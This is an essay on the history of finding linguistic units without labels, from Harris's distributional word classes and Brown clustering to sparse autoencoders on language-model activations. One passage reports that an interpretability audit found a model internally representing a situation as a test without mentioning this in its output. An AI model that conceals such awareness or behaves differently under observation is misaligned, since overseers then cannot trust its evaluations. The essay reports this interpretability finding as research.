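# From distributional word classes to sparse dictionary features: a history of finding units without labels

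## What it means to find units without labels

Finding units without labels means working out the basic parts of a system from statistical regularities in its data, with no list of the parts to start from. In the 1930s, American linguists tried to identify the sounds and word classes of a language purely from where each item occurs. Computer scientists later automated the counting and began to represent words as lists of numbers instead of sorting them into classes. Since about 2021, researchers have applied similar ideas to the insides of AI language models, mostly using sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that break a model's internal numbers into a few reusable parts. A "unit" can therefore be a group of words, a direction in a space of numbers, or a component that recurs in many different sums.

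### Words, contexts and labels

A corpus is a body of text or transcribed speech collected for study. The number of words in a corpus depends on which of two senses of "word" is meant. Gertrude Stein's line "Rose is a rose is a rose is a rose", an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Types and Tokens*, contains three words if we count only distinct words (treating "Rose" and "rose" as the same) and ten if we count every occurrence. The philosopher C. S. Peirce called the three *types* and the ten *tokens*. The Brown corpus of American English has about 38,000 types and a million tokens, according to Jurafsky and Martin's standard textbook, *Speech and Language Processing* (2025). Each type occurs about 26 times on average, but the average is misleading because words like *the* make up a large share of any text, while many types occur only once or twice.

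"Token" has since gained another meaning in writing about language models, where it is a word or part of a word that a model takes in as one item.

The context of a word is whatever surrounds one occurrence of it. Researchers may define this as the neighbouring words, the grammatical frame or the whole document. The word's distribution is the set of all its contexts, with their frequencies. The linguist Zellig Harris gave a similar definition in 1951, before machines could count contexts on any scale. Lenci and Sahlgren's *Distributional Semantics* traces the field's main root to Harris and the other American structuralists. The distributional hypothesis is that words with similar distributions have similar meanings or grammatical roles. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, *cat* and *dog* both fit the gap in "I just took my __ to the vet". Harris's own example was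 *oculist* and *eye-doctor*, which have almost the same surroundings, while *oculist* and *lawyer* share only some.

In 1962 another linguist, Paul Garvin, proposed that a machine might group words by their environments, and assumed that the resulting groups would be of semantic interest. Much of the later work tested that assumption.

In supervised learning, people mark a set of examples with the right answers (this word is a noun, this review is favourable) and a program learns to reproduce the marks. The result is easy to check, at least in principle, by holding back some of the marked examples and counting the program's errors on them. In unsupervised learning, the program gets the data without marks, so there are no marked answers to check its results against.

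Many modern methods fall between supervised and unsupervised learning. A program guesses the next word of a text, and the text supplies the correct answer. Jurafsky and Martin call this self-supervision. Such methods still belong in this history because nobody has told the program about nouns, fruit, or any other unit that might be found inside it.

### Four words in a table

Take a window of four words on either side of a target word and count what falls inside it. In the snippet "is traditionally followed by cherry pie, a traditional dessert", *pie* gets one mark in the row for *cherry*. Jurafsky and Martin give the totals for four words in a Wikipedia corpus, of which these are four columns:

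| | pie | sugar | data | computer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cherry | 442 | 25 | 8 | 2 |
| strawberry | 60 | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| digital | 5 | 4 | 1,683 | 1,670 |
| information | 5 | 13 | 3,982 | 3,325 |

The full table would have a column for every word in the vocabulary, typically 10,000 to 50,000, and most cells would be zero.

Even in this fragment, the top two rows look alike, and so do the bottom two. Each row is a vector, or list of numbers. The obvious way to measure how well two vectors agree is the dot product, which multiplies them column by column and adds up the results. This gives 26,995 for *cherry* and *strawberry* but 41,041 for *cherry* and *information*, wrongly making the second pair look more alike. This happens because *information* is so common. *Cherry* occurs with *data* only eight times, but multiplying that by the 3,982 times *information* does adds more to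 the total than the pie column adds for *cherry* and *strawberry*.

The usual repair is to divide by the lengths of the two vectors:

cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| |w|)

Here |v| is the square root of the sum of the squares of v's entries. The result is the cosine of the angle between the vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way, however long they are, and 0 when there is no column where both are nonzero. (The cosine can be as low as −1 for vectors with negative entries, but counts are never negative.) *Digital* and *information* now score 0.996, *cherry* and *strawberry* 0.969, and *cherry* and *information* 0.018. The arithmetic didn't use the meaning of any word, so replacing all eight words with code numbers would give the same results.

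The choice of context window affects which words count as similar. Levy and Goldberg, whose experiment Jurafsky and Martin describe, looked for the words most similar to *Hogwarts*, the school in the Harry Potter books. With two words of context on each side, they got other fictional schools, such as Sunnydale. With five, they got Dumbledore and Malfoy. Both lists are reasonable, but a narrow window favours words of the same kind, while a wide one favours words on the same topic. The meaning of "similar distribution" therefore depends on what is counted as context.

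### A class, a vector or a sum

The same table can yield three quite different sorts of unit.

One option is to group the rows by merging the two most similar, *digital* and *information*, then the next two, until two groups remain. These induced classes have no names, but a reader would call them fruit and computing. A class is easy to inspect but loses a lot of detail. *Strawberry* appears near *sugar* about once for every three times it appears near *pie*, while for *cherry* the ratio is about one to eighteen, and grouping both words as fruit removes that difference.

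Another option is to use the row itself as the word's representation. This avoids drawing boundaries and lets a program rank the whole vocabulary by closeness to any given word. Later methods shorten the row to between 50 and 1,000 numbers, which works better in practice, but the columns no longer have headings like *pie*, and the individual numbers have no clear interpretation.

The remaining option is to describe every row as a sum of a few shared components. Suppose there are two of them, over the columns in the order above:

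- A = (10, 1, 0, 0)
- B = (0, 0, 11, 10)

Then *cherry* is roughly 44 × A, or (440, 44, 0, 0), and *strawberry* is roughly 6 × A. *Digital* is about 160 × B and *information* about 350 × B. The fit is rough (*strawberry* gets a *sugar* count of 6 instead of 19), but eight numbers for the components and one for each word now approximate the table.

With only these four words, this is a more complicated way to make two classes. The difference appears when a word has mixed uses. An invented row for *apple*, which is both a fruit and a computer company, might be (300, 30, 1100, 1000). Its cosine with *digital* is 0.98 and with *cherry* only 0.21, so grouping by cosine would put *apple* with the computing words and lose its use as a fruit. Written as a sum, the row is exactly 30 × A + 100 × B, which shows both uses.

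A set of components like this is a dictionary, and the components are its atoms. Sankaran (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders*, a set of course notes, gives the general form, which for a single data vector x comes to:

x ≈ c + z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + … + z_K v_K, with only a few of the z's different from zero

The v's are the atoms, which are the same for all the data. The z's are the amounts of each atom in this particular vector, and c is a constant (zero in the example). The most important condition is that only a few z's are active. Without it, four atoms, one for each column, would rebuild every row perfectly, and we would learn nothing beyond the original table.

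### The same table inside a language model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. In an illustration from Jurafsky and Martin (2026), the probability that the next word after "So long and thanks for" is *all* is 0.44, and the probability that it is *the* is 0.33. Modern language models are neural networks, which are built from layers of small computing units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by a set of weights and passes on a single number. Training sets the weights, which normally stay fixed afterward. The list of numbers that the network computes at a given layer for a given token is called an activation, and it changes with the input. The activation for *mouse* can differ between "a mouse ran" and "a mouse broke", whereas a traditional word vector for *mouse* is the same wherever the word occurs.

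We can also make a table of activations by running a large amount of text through the model and recording one row per token at some layer. As before, we can group the rows, keep them, or break them into sums. But this time the columns have no descriptive headings. Anyone can see that *cherry* and *strawberry* belong together, while a column of activations is identified only as the output of a numbered unit, such as unit 2,071.

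People want to read these rows because developers design only the training process and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2025). Reading them can matter for safety. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a label-free method that turns activations into sentences. When Anthropic audited its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release, this method revealed signs that the model was representing a situation as a test when its written output did not mention this. A researcher can also search activations for a concept chosen in advance, but that finds only what someone thought to look for, and nobody has a list of everything the activations represent. "Feature", the usual word for a property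 that a model really represents, has no settled definition. Estimates of how much people understand also vary widely. Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that a network's own neurons are legible as they stand, which would make induced features largely unnecessary. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center replied that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, according to a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting in *Media Monitor* (2026).

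### Three questions for every method

Many methods start from random numbers, so running one again with a different random start (the seed) can produce different units. Even without randomness, the units depend on settings that someone has to choose. With three groups of words instead of two, *cherry* and *strawberry* fall into different groups. Replacing atom A with two atoms, one for *pie* alone and one for *sugar* alone, reproduces the *pie* and *sugar* counts of both fruits exactly, but each word then needs two active atoms instead of one. The counts alone can't determine which dictionary is right. This matters much more if the units are claimed to exist in the language or the model than if they are only a convenient summary. The choice of data raises the same issue. Sharkey and colleagues point out that the latents of a sparse autoencoder, its candidate features, depend on its training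 data, which is a problem for a method that people hoped would identify the fundamental units of a network's computation.

*Would a meaningless procedure score as well?* If a person labels the four words in the table as fruit or computing, and these labels serve as the gold standard, the grouping by cosine matches them perfectly. But a second procedure could ignore the neighbours and use only the row totals, which are 477, 79, 3,362 and 7,325. Putting words with totals under 1,000 in one group and the rest in the other also gives a perfect match, though it measures only how common the words are. Splitting the four words into two pairs at random would match one time in three. A perfect score is therefore very weak evidence here until someone compares it with the scores of meaningless procedures like these, which are known as null baselines. Four words are an easy case, but larger data sets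 also contain regularities, above all word frequency, that a procedure can exploit without finding anything of interest.

*What can be done with the units that could not be done without them?* Grouping cherries with strawberries tells us nothing new. Word vectors, though, let a program that classifies reviews as favourable or unfavourable handle words absent from its labelled examples, provided those examples include words with similar vectors. This improves on treating each word as an unrelated string of letters. But the units should be compared with the best available way of doing the task without them, which is often plain supervised learning on a few labelled examples.

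A good answer to one of these questions does not guarantee a good answer to the others. Sorting words alphabetically, for example, gives the same groups every time and is useful for looking things up, but no one thinks the words beginning with *c* form a natural class of English.

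## Word classes from substitution: structural linguistics, 1930s to 1957

American linguists of the 1930s distrusted descriptions that forced every language into the categories of Latin. Leonard Bloomfield, whose textbook *Language* (1933) shaped the field, objected to the assumption that all languages have, for example, subjects and predicates. He wanted linguists to generalize only from what they had observed. A linguist who started without a list of word classes therefore had to derive the classes from utterances.

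Bloomfield treated form and meaning as inseparable and wanted only to free linguistics from psychology, according to Peter Matthews's history of the period (reviewed in Langendoen 1995). However, he called the statement of meanings the weak point of language study, and he defined the grammatical function of a form as the positions in which it can appear. Positions are much easier to list than meanings, and his successors built their method on them. Matthews finds the first clear statement of this method in a 1946 article by Zellig Harris of the University of Pennsylvania, who gave the full version in *Methods in Structural Linguistics* (1951).

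### From sounds to word classes

Speech does not come divided into units, so linguists have to divide it. Harris began with a judgment any native speaker can make, which is whether two utterances are repetitions of each other. An English speaker hears a repetition when two people say *pin* at different speeds and pitches, but hears a contrast between *pin* and *bin*. The linguist then swaps parts of the utterances to find where the contrast lies. Nevin, a linguist who knew Harris and edited a collection on his influence, describes these contrasts as the fundamental data of the method.

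The linguist then groups the sounds into phonemes, the sound units of the language, according to where they occur rather than how alike they sound. The *p* in *pin* comes with a puff of air that the *p* in *spin* lacks. These two sounds never occur in the same position, so the difference between them can't distinguish English words, and Harris's rule allows us to count them as one phoneme. *P* and *b* do occur in the same position, and exchanging them turns *pin* into *bin*, so they are separate phonemes.

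Phonemes combine into morphemes, such as *walk* and *-ed*. In 1955 Harris proposed finding the boundaries between morphemes by counting how many different phonemes could come next at each point in an utterance. The count tends to fall inside a morpheme, because the morpheme's beginning rules out most continuations. It tends to jump at the end, because after *walk*, for example, the next phoneme may begin *-ed*, *-ing* or almost any new word.

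Word classes come from substitution. Sahlgren (2008), in *The distributional hypothesis*, gives the frame "the wolf is __", which accepts both *hungry* and *thirsty*. Two more frames and three more words make a small test:

| | The wolf is __ | The __ wolf ran | The __ is here |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| hungry | yes | yes | no |
| thirsty | yes | yes | no |
| asleep | yes | no | no |
| dog | no | no | yes |
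| fox | no | no | yes |

*Hungry* and *thirsty* have identical rows, so they go into one class, and *dog* and *fox* go into another. We would have put *asleep* with *hungry* if we had used only the left-hand frame, but nobody says "the asleep wolf ran". We can give *asleep* its own class, make it a subclass of the *hungry* words, or decide that the middle frame doesn't matter.

Adding frames does not settle which words belong in the same class. *Dog* fits "She is training a guide __" but *fox* hardly does, and with enough frames like that, almost every word would end up in a class of its own. The linguist therefore has to decide how much difference to allow within a class. Harris's own definition, which Lenci and Sahlgren quote, puts two items together if their distributions are "in some sense" the same, and most of the practical difficulty is in deciding what that sense should be.

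Once words are grouped into classes, the classes can replace individual words in the frames. "The wolf is __" becomes "The N is __", where N is the class containing *wolf*, *dog* and *fox*. The same test works on sequences of words. *Hungry wolf* fits more or less wherever *wolf* does, and Harris wrote this as AN = N, where A is the class of *hungry*. The formula can apply to its own result, which gives *old hungry wolf*, *grey old hungry wolf* and so on without end, so a description that began as a way of sorting recorded utterances also predicts unrecorded ones. Bach pointed out in *Structural Linguistics and the Philosophy of Science* (1965) that this repetition takes the description beyond any finite corpus.

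### Why Harris kept meaning out

Harris rejected the convenient definition of a noun as a word for a person or thing, mainly because any description of a language must itself use language. A chemist can describe salt in English without presupposing anything about salt, but a linguist describing English has to use English or another language that needs the same kind of analysis. Even algebraic symbols eventually need definitions in ordinary words. The linguist therefore can't define the units using ready-made concepts such as "thing" or "action".

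In Harris's view, the structure of a language consists of departures from equal chance in how its units combine. Some combinations occur and others do not. If every unit could follow every other equally often, the language would have no structure. The best grammar is the shortest adequate statement of these departures.

Nevin admits that Harris did not put the argument this way in the 1930s and 1940s, but thinks it was already his reason for restricting himself to distribution. This is a defender's sympathetic reading, though Harris's early reviews do fit it. The argument concerns where an analysis may start. It leaves open how far the analysis can get from there, so it does not prove that distribution is sufficient.

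Bloomfield had a more practical reason for not relying on meaning. He wrote that nothing in the forms *wolf*, *fox* and *dog* shows how their meanings are related, and that working out the relation is a problem for the zoologist. Linguists can't wait for definitions of everything people talk about, because those definitions will never be complete.

The substitution procedure depends on people who understand the language. We have to ask an English speaker whether "the asleep wolf ran" is acceptable. Harris accepted such judgments because they are easier to control than reports about meaning. His classes are unlabelled because nobody tells the linguist which words are adjectives, but a speaker still has to judge whether each word fits each context. Later methods replaced these judgments with counts from a corpus, but an acceptable combination that is rare may have a count of zero, just like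 an impossible one.

### What distribution says about meaning

Harris excluded meaning from his procedure but thought the results would still reflect it. In his 1954 article "Distributional Structure", the source of the *oculist* and *lawyer* example, he argued that if A and B differ more in meaning than A and C do, then the distributions of A and B will often differ more too. Lenci and Sahlgren note that he never stated the distributional hypothesis outright, and this argument is the closest he came.

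Harris's claim is weaker than the use people later made of it. He reasoned from meaning to distribution, while a program that has only a corpus must go from distribution to meaning, and the two directions are not equivalent. *Hot* and *cold* share most of their contexts, since both can describe soup, weather and hands, but they are opposites. Sahlgren concedes that simple distributional models can't tell synonyms from antonyms, and calls the distributional hypothesis "a strong methodological claim with a weak semantic foundation". The hypothesis specifies neither which contexts to count nor which kind of similarity they will reveal.

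Sahlgren defends the broad notion of similarity by arguing that people readily judge how similar two words are in meaning, without asking what sort of similarity is intended, and largely agree with each other. This makes broad similarity reasonable to measure, though it doesn't help anyone who wants a list of synonyms.

Harris himself noted that the same context can fit two meanings, since a person may have "bumped into a pole" in a minor accident or by meeting an acquaintance from Warsaw. But experiments provide evidence that grammatical contexts carry information about meaning. Many languages use clauses like "that it rained" mainly with verbs that have mental content, such as *think* and *know*. Lila Gleitman and colleagues, whose work Nevin summarizes, found that infants and toddlers use such regularities to interpret verbs. They argue that watching the scene is not enough to learn what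 words mean, since children blind from birth still come to understand *look* and *green*. At least for verbs, this supports a correlation between distribution and meaning, which is all that Harris claimed.

### Firth's wider context

The British linguist J. R. Firth wrote in 1957, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps". Brunila and LaViolette (2022) read Firth and Harris closely in *What company do words keep?* and found two different theories, so the usual pairing of the two men in introductions to the subject is misleading.

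Firth's sentence was about collocation, the tendency of particular words to occur together, as *green* and *paint* do in "green paint". Harris's substitution test instead relates *green* to *blue*, which could replace it. Linguists call the first relation syntagmatic and the second paradigmatic. Sahlgren points out that recording which words occur together captures the syntagmatic relation, while comparing words by their shared neighbours captures the paradigmatic one.

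Firth also treated collocation as only one of several kinds of meaning. He had worked as an assistant to the anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski, and took from him the idea of a "context of situation", which includes the participants, their words and actions, the relevant objects, and the effects of the talk. Firth's student T. F. Mitchell applied the idea to buying and selling in the markets of Cyrenaica, in what is now Libya. There the relevant context included the traders' occupations, origins and education, which need not appear in a transcript.

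Firth used substitution too, but with an extra check. Take these two sentences:

- They go by night.
- They go by night after night.

*Past* can replace *by* in the longer sentence without changing the other words, but in the shorter one it produces nonsense. *By* is a preposition in one sentence and an adverb in the other, so whether *by* and *past* are substitutable depends on the sentence. A procedure that pools all occurrences of *by* into a single row will lose this distinction.

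Combining data from different speakers is also a problem. Harris assumed that the speech of a person or community was normally consistent enough to count as one dialect. William Labov, who studied speech in New York City, found so much inconsistency, even within individual speakers, that he rejected this assumption.

Firth had written about "contextual distribution" as early as 1935, but later decided that distribution was useful but could not be the main principle of a theory. He was notoriously vague about how to apply his alternative. Brunila and LaViolette conclude that Harris's approach dominates modern work on word meaning, even though Firth supplied the slogan. They seem right, and Harris's approach probably dominates because a corpus records neighbouring words but usually little about the situation in which they were used.

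### Chao's several solutions

Harris's procedure assumes that we can cut speech into units, but the linguist Yuen Ren Chao had already argued in *The Non-uniqueness of Phonemic Solutions of Phonetic Systems* (1934) that there may be several legitimate ways to do so. He held that a phonemic analysis is good or bad for a particular purpose, and that different purposes may favour different analyses.

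*From non-uniqueness to the best solution in phonemic analysis* (Duanmu, 2017) gives an example. Suppose a language has ten syllables: *pa, ta, ka, ha, sa, pha, tha, kha, tsa* and *tsha*, where *ph* is a *p* with a puff of air. If we treat *ph* as *p* followed by *h*, and *tsh* as *t* followed by *s* and *h*, the language needs only five consonants (*p, t, k, h, s*), but a syllable may begin with one, two or three of them. We could instead treat combinations such as *ph*, *ts* and *tsh* as single sounds. The language then needs ten consonants, but every syllable is one consonant and a vowel.

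The five-consonant system needs a rule to limit how its consonants combine. Strings of one to three consonants, chosen freely from five, give 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 possible beginnings, and only ten occur. The rule that excludes the other 145 is fairly short (*s* may follow *t*, and *h* may follow *p*, *t*, *k* or *ts*). The ten-consonant system has a longer list of consonants but needs no such rule. Both systems describe exactly the same syllables, so the list of syllables alone can't show which is right.

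Duanmu replies that Chao was wrong to assume that no common criteria exist, and tests this on the Chinese of Chengdu, which has 326 syllables, ignoring tone. The study compares four analyses on seven criteria: rhyme in poetry, the structure of the rhyming part of the syllable, explanation of missing syllables, economy, phonetic facts, consistency of syllable size, and fit with a theory of sound features.

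The finest analysis has only 19 phonemes, while the one Duanmu prefers has 46 because it treats a cluster such as *tshw* as one consonant. But both give 39 possible syllable beginnings, so the finest analysis is no more economical by that count.

If *tshw* were four consonants in a row, as the finest analysis has it, syllables that begin with it should take longer to say than syllables that begin with a single consonant. But Duanmu cites measurements of six speakers of standard Mandarin in which syllables beginning with one, two or three consonants (as the finest analysis counts them) lasted between 310 and 353 milliseconds, and syllables with more consonants did not tend to last longer. The 46-phoneme analysis meets all seven criteria, including timing and syllable size, which the finest analysis fails.

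This is a good answer to the claim that any analysis is acceptable, but the comparison in which the winning analysis scored seven out of seven was not entirely neutral. That analysis builds on Duanmu's own earlier work, as does part of the feature theory used as a criterion. One of the tests rewards simple and uniform syllables, which the analysis was designed to produce. In other measurements that Duanmu discusses, some syllables with more phonemes do last longer. Most of these differences have another explanation, such as the greater length of the vowel *a*, but one remains unexplained.

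Chao's view also holds in a modest form. Where one analysis is more economical and another fits the phonetics better, the choice would depend on what we want the analysis for. We don't have to weigh the criteria here, because the 46-phoneme analysis wins on all of them. Distributional evidence left several possible solutions. Timing measurements helped reduce their number and did the most to separate the two leading candidates. Sparse autoencoders also allow multiple solutions, since their latents can differ from one training run to another.

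### God's truth and hocus-pocus

In 1952, Fred Householder reviewed Harris's 1951 book and gave linguists two lasting labels. "God's truth" linguists believe that a language has a structure and their job is to find it, while "hocus-pocus" linguists believe that they impose a structure on a mass of data.

Much of what Harris wrote suggests a hocus-pocus view of linguistics. In 1940 he wrote that the patterns linguists find need not have "a metaphysical reality in linguistics". In his book, he described the purpose of descriptive work as a compact representation of the utterances in the corpus. Bach complained that this sounds like merely rearranging the data. In 1954 Harris saw no harm in having several different descriptions, as long as each could be converted into the others and any special conditions were explicit and measurable.

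However, Harris also compared the linguist's analysis of speech to the physicist's analysis of physical events, which physicists don't think they invent. He took the contrasts that speakers hear as given. He also expected the same procedure to produce different results for different languages because the languages themselves differ, which would not happen if the structure came entirely from the linguist.

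Householder's labels conflate the question of whether there are facts an analysis can get wrong with the question of whether those facts determine a single analysis. Harris thought there were such facts but that they allowed more than one analysis. Chao's ten syllables show how this is possible. We can convert the five-consonant spelling into the ten-consonant one and back without losing information, and either would be wrong if it allowed the syllable *psa*.

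Some divisions seem to exist independently of the linguist's choices. In an essay that Nevin summarizes, Frank Harary and Stephen Helmreich drew a graph that joins two phonemes if one follows the other in a text. They then looked for the way to split the phonemes into two groups that separates as many joined pairs as possible. In the word *banana*, every neighbouring pair joins *a* to either *b* or *n*. In several very different languages, the best split was recognizably the one between vowels and consonants, which is hard to call hocus-pocus because the calculation used no information about how the sounds are made. But vowels and consonants are among the easiest classes to find in language, and finer ones, such as that of *asleep*, may well depend on where the linguist sets the boundary.

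### Discovery, decision and evaluation

The best-known attack on the whole programme came from Harris's student Noam Chomsky. Chomsky (1957), in *Syntactic Structures*, distinguished three things that we might ask a linguistic theory to provide:

- A *discovery procedure* takes a corpus and produces the correct grammar.
- A *decision procedure* takes a corpus and a proposed grammar and determines whether that grammar is the best one for the language.
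- An *evaluation procedure* takes a corpus and two proposed grammars and determines which is better.

Chomsky thought that linguists were aiming for a discovery procedure and should settle for an evaluation procedure. He insisted that a discovery procedure be practical, because an impractical one is trivial to devise. If the best grammar is the shortest, we could list every possible string of symbols in order of length and test each until we found a grammar of the language. This search would be impractical because, with 50 symbols, there are about 10^170 strings of length 100 alone.

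His general argument was that researchers in other sciences do not expect so much. Physicists have no mechanical method for producing theories from data, and most scientists could not hope for even a general mechanical method of choosing between theories. People may arrive at a grammar by intuition, guesswork or experience. The grammar should be judged by whether it is simpler as a whole than its rivals and meets outside tests of adequacy.

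Chomsky also argued that the search for a discovery procedure had distorted the results. A step-by-step procedure has to find the phonemes before the morphemes to avoid circularity. Many linguists therefore refused to let facts about morphemes influence the choice of phonemes, and they treated each morpheme as literally a sequence of phonemes. This works for *walked*, where the past tense is a final *t* sound, but it works badly for *took*, which has no obvious piece that means "past". Chomsky instead represented *took* as *take* + past at one level and let a rule convert this into sounds at another. Someone who only has to evaluate grammars can avoid the circularity by proposing phonemes and morphemes together and judging the combination.

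I find the argument from distortion stronger than the one from other sciences because it traces a specific error to a specific requirement. The lack of discovery procedures in other sciences shows only that we have no right to expect one. Bach, who supported Chomsky, conceded that nobody could prove such procedures impossible. He argued by analogy with mathematics, where no mechanical method is guaranteed to find a proof or show that none exists. But a method can be useful without a guarantee for every case. *Syntactic Structures* itself allows, in a footnote, that partial discovery procedures may provide hints or narrow the choice to a few grammars to evaluate.

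Harris's defenders say that he never meant his methods as practical discovery procedures, and Nevin cites several earlier writers who agree. Harris's book supports them. Near the start, he writes that linguists in practice use shortcuts and guesses, and he offers the procedures as a way to check afterwards that the results are valid. Lin (2000) instead defends the idea of discovery procedures, arguing that it can still lead to discoveries about language and the mind. In the essay that Nevin summarizes, Lin suggests that Harris's procedures might describe how a child acquires a grammar, regardless of how linguists work.

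The reply is largely right about Harris's intentions, but his 1955 method for finding morpheme boundaries works by counting, and a machine could carry it out. Even so, Nevin describes the result as a preliminary segmentation. Chomsky listed Harris's work, along with an article Chomsky himself had published in 1953, among proposals that had discovery as their goal, and added that such proposals often turned out to provide only a means of evaluation. He did not simply accuse Harris of believing in a machine for writing grammars.

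Even with these corrections, Harris and Chomsky disagreed about how to justify a grammar. Harris wanted every conclusion to be traceable to the data by explicit distributional steps, however the linguist had first thought of it. Chomsky did not require this, provided that the finished grammar did better than the alternatives. His approach therefore depends on a measure of "better", which the book leaves unfinished. Chomsky appeals to simplicity throughout the book but says that a rigorous account of it is beyond its scope. The two also disagreed about distribution itself. As Bach put it, Harris's approach took distribution as given and used it to define the units, while for Chomsky a grammar had to explain it.

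In a separate argument against statistics, Chomsky offered "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as an example of a sentence that is grammatical but not probable. Researchers answered this argument in later decades with statistical models of word classes.

Harris's influence on those later models is only partly documented. His work on sublanguages, the restricted varieties of language used in fields such as medicine, influenced early information retrieval, partly through Naomi Sager, who took her doctorate at Pennsylvania. But Brunila and LaViolette found that the papers of the 1990s that turned words into vectors generally cited neither Harris nor Firth, although a few papers on word statistics from around 1990 did. Harris was cited frequently only after 2013, when word vectors were already successful. Much of the ancestry that textbooks now give these methods was therefore attributed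 afterwards, and a resemblance to Harris's procedure is not enough to show that anyone was following it.

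## Brown clustering and its contemporaries, 1990 to 1996

Around 1990, researchers at IBM's Thomas J. Watson Research Center needed word classes for speech recognition. The sounds a recogniser receives usually fit several strings of words, and it has to work out which is most likely in English. The usual approach was to count how often each word follows the one or two words before it, but most possible sequences never appear, however much text is collected. In 365,893,263 words of English, the IBM group found only 14.5 million of the 68 billion word pairs that its vocabulary allowed, and more than half of the pairs it found occurred only once. The group estimated that about 15% of the three-word sequences in any new text would be missing from its counts.

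Brown, deSouza and colleagues (1992), in *Class-Based n-gram Models of Natural Language*, proposed to fill the gaps by pooling the counts of similar words, a method now known as Brown clustering. If *Thursday* and *Friday* have much the same neighbours, the words that follow one are evidence about what may follow the other. The idea is close to Harris's substitution test, but the paper does not cite Harris. It mostly cites work on speech recognition, statistics and information theory.

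### The class bigram model

A bigram is a pair of adjacent words. In the class bigram model, every word belongs to exactly one class, and the probability of a word depends only on the class of the word before it:

P(w₂ | w₁) = P(c₂ | c₁) × P(w₂ | c₂)

Here w₁ and w₂ are adjacent words, c₁ and c₂ are their classes, and the bar means "given". To estimate the chance that *Friday* follows *on*, the model multiplies the chance that a weekday comes next by *Friday*'s share of all the weekdays in the text. That share is the same whatever word came before, so the model can't represent the fact that people say "Thank God it's Friday" but hardly ever "Thank God it's Thursday".

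A bigram model of 260,741 separate words has about 68 billion probabilities to estimate, while a model that groups those words into 1,000 classes has about 1.26 million.

The classes should make the text as probable as possible. To score a division of the vocabulary into classes, take the logarithm of the probability that the model gives each word, and average over the whole text:

L = Σ P(w₁w₂) log [P(c₂ | c₁) × P(w₂ | c₂)]

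The sum runs over all word pairs, and P(w₁w₂) is the pair's share of the text. Because each word has only one class, P(w₂ | c₂) equals P(w₂) / P(c₂). Substituting this and separating the logarithm into two parts gives

L = Σ P(w₂) log P(w₂) + Σ P(c₁c₂) log [P(c₁c₂) / (P(c₁) P(c₂))]

The left-hand sum depends only on how common each word is, so it is the same for every set of classes. The right-hand sum is the average mutual information of adjacent classes, which measures how much knowing one word's class reduces our uncertainty about the next word's class. For a long text, the classes that make the text most probable are therefore those with the highest mutual information. Harris had described linguistic structure as departures from equal chance, and mutual information measures something very similar, namely how far the classes depart from following one another at random.

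In a text where *the* or *a* alternates with *cat* or *dog*, and each choice is equally likely and independent of the others, eight adjacent pairs occur (*the cat*, *the dog*, *a cat*, *a dog* and the same four in reverse). Each makes up an eighth of all adjacent pairs. Each word makes up a quarter of the text, so random ordering would make each pair only a sixteenth. The pairs that occur are therefore twice as common as chance predicts, and adjacent words share log₂ 2 = 1 bit of information.

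Merging *cat* with *dog* leaves four class pairs. Each accounts for a quarter of the total, twice the eighth expected by chance, so the mutual information between adjacent classes is still 1 bit. The merger loses no information because *cat* and *dog* had the same neighbours in the same proportions.

Merging *the* with *cat* gives a class X that makes up half the text. A quarter of all adjacent pairs are X followed by X, as chance predicts, and X's pairings with *a* and *dog* are also at chance level. Only *a dog* and *dog a* are more common than chance predicts. Each occurs twice as often and contributes an eighth of a bit, for a total of 0.25 bits of mutual information. After X, the model can no longer predict whether an article or a noun comes next.

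### Merging, moving and adding words

Brown and colleagues knew of no practical way to find the best set of classes, or even to confirm that a given set was the best. They used a greedy method, which takes the best available step each time without looking further ahead:

1. Put every word in a class of its own.
2. Merge the two classes whose merger loses the least mutual information.
3. Repeat until the desired number of classes remains.
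4. Go through the vocabulary, moving each word to whichever class gives the highest mutual information, and stop when no single move helps.

The last step often improved the result, which shows that some of the merges were mistakes. It can still miss improvements that require moving two words at once, and the group thought that searching for those would take too much computation.

Even the merging took a lot of computation. In a naive implementation, the work grows with the fifth power of the vocabulary size, so doubling the vocabulary multiplies the work by 32. The group reduced this to the third power by storing partial sums and updating only those that a merger affects, which made the method practical for up to about 5,000 words. If the merging continues until a single class remains, the order of the mergers forms a tree. In a tree of the 1,000 most common words in a collection of office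 letters, *day*, *year*, *week*, *month* and *quarter* ended up on neighbouring branches.

For larger vocabularies, the group began with only the most common words. To get 1,000 classes, they gave each of the 1,000 most common words its own class. They then added the 1,001st word as a new class and merged the two classes whose merger lost the least average mutual information, which brought the total back to 1,000. They repeated this for every remaining word in order of frequency. The classes therefore form early, from common words with plentiful counts. Rare words are added late, and their placement depends on the few neighbours they happen to have in the text.

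### Two tables of classes

The group used this variant to sort all 260,741 words into 1,000 classes, and published two tables of examples. One contains classes that they found particularly interesting, and the other contains classes selected at random. These are the leading words of four classes from each:

| Hand-picked | Selected at random |
| --- | --- |
| Friday, Monday, Thursday, Wednesday | ask, remind, instruct, urge |
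| June, March, July, April | little, prima, moment's, trifle |
| John, George, James, Bob | industry, producers, makers, fishery |
| feet, miles, pounds, degrees | Minister, mover, Sydneys, Minster |

The hand-picked classes are impressive for a program that used only counts of adjacent words. One consists of *that*, *tha* and *theat*, so the method grouped a word with its misspellings.

The random table is much more mixed. Some of its classes are good, such as the one with *annual*, *monthly*, *daily* and *weekly*, although it also includes *convertible*. Others make sense only because their words have similar neighbours. One includes *little*, *tad*, *minute's*, *tinker's* and *hornet's*, most of which commonly follow *a*, as in "a hornet's nest". Another includes *industry*, *Arabia*, *medalist* and *inhalation*. Brown and colleagues conceded that treating *little* and *prima* alike was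 less reasonable than treating *John* and *George* alike.

Even the random table probably makes the method look better than it is. An average class has 260 words, but the tables show at most the ten most common and leave out any word that occurs fewer than ten times. About 70,000 words in the vocabulary occurred only one to three times, so none of them appear. Publishing a random sample was still good practice, because without it readers could not have told how typical the weekday and month classes were.

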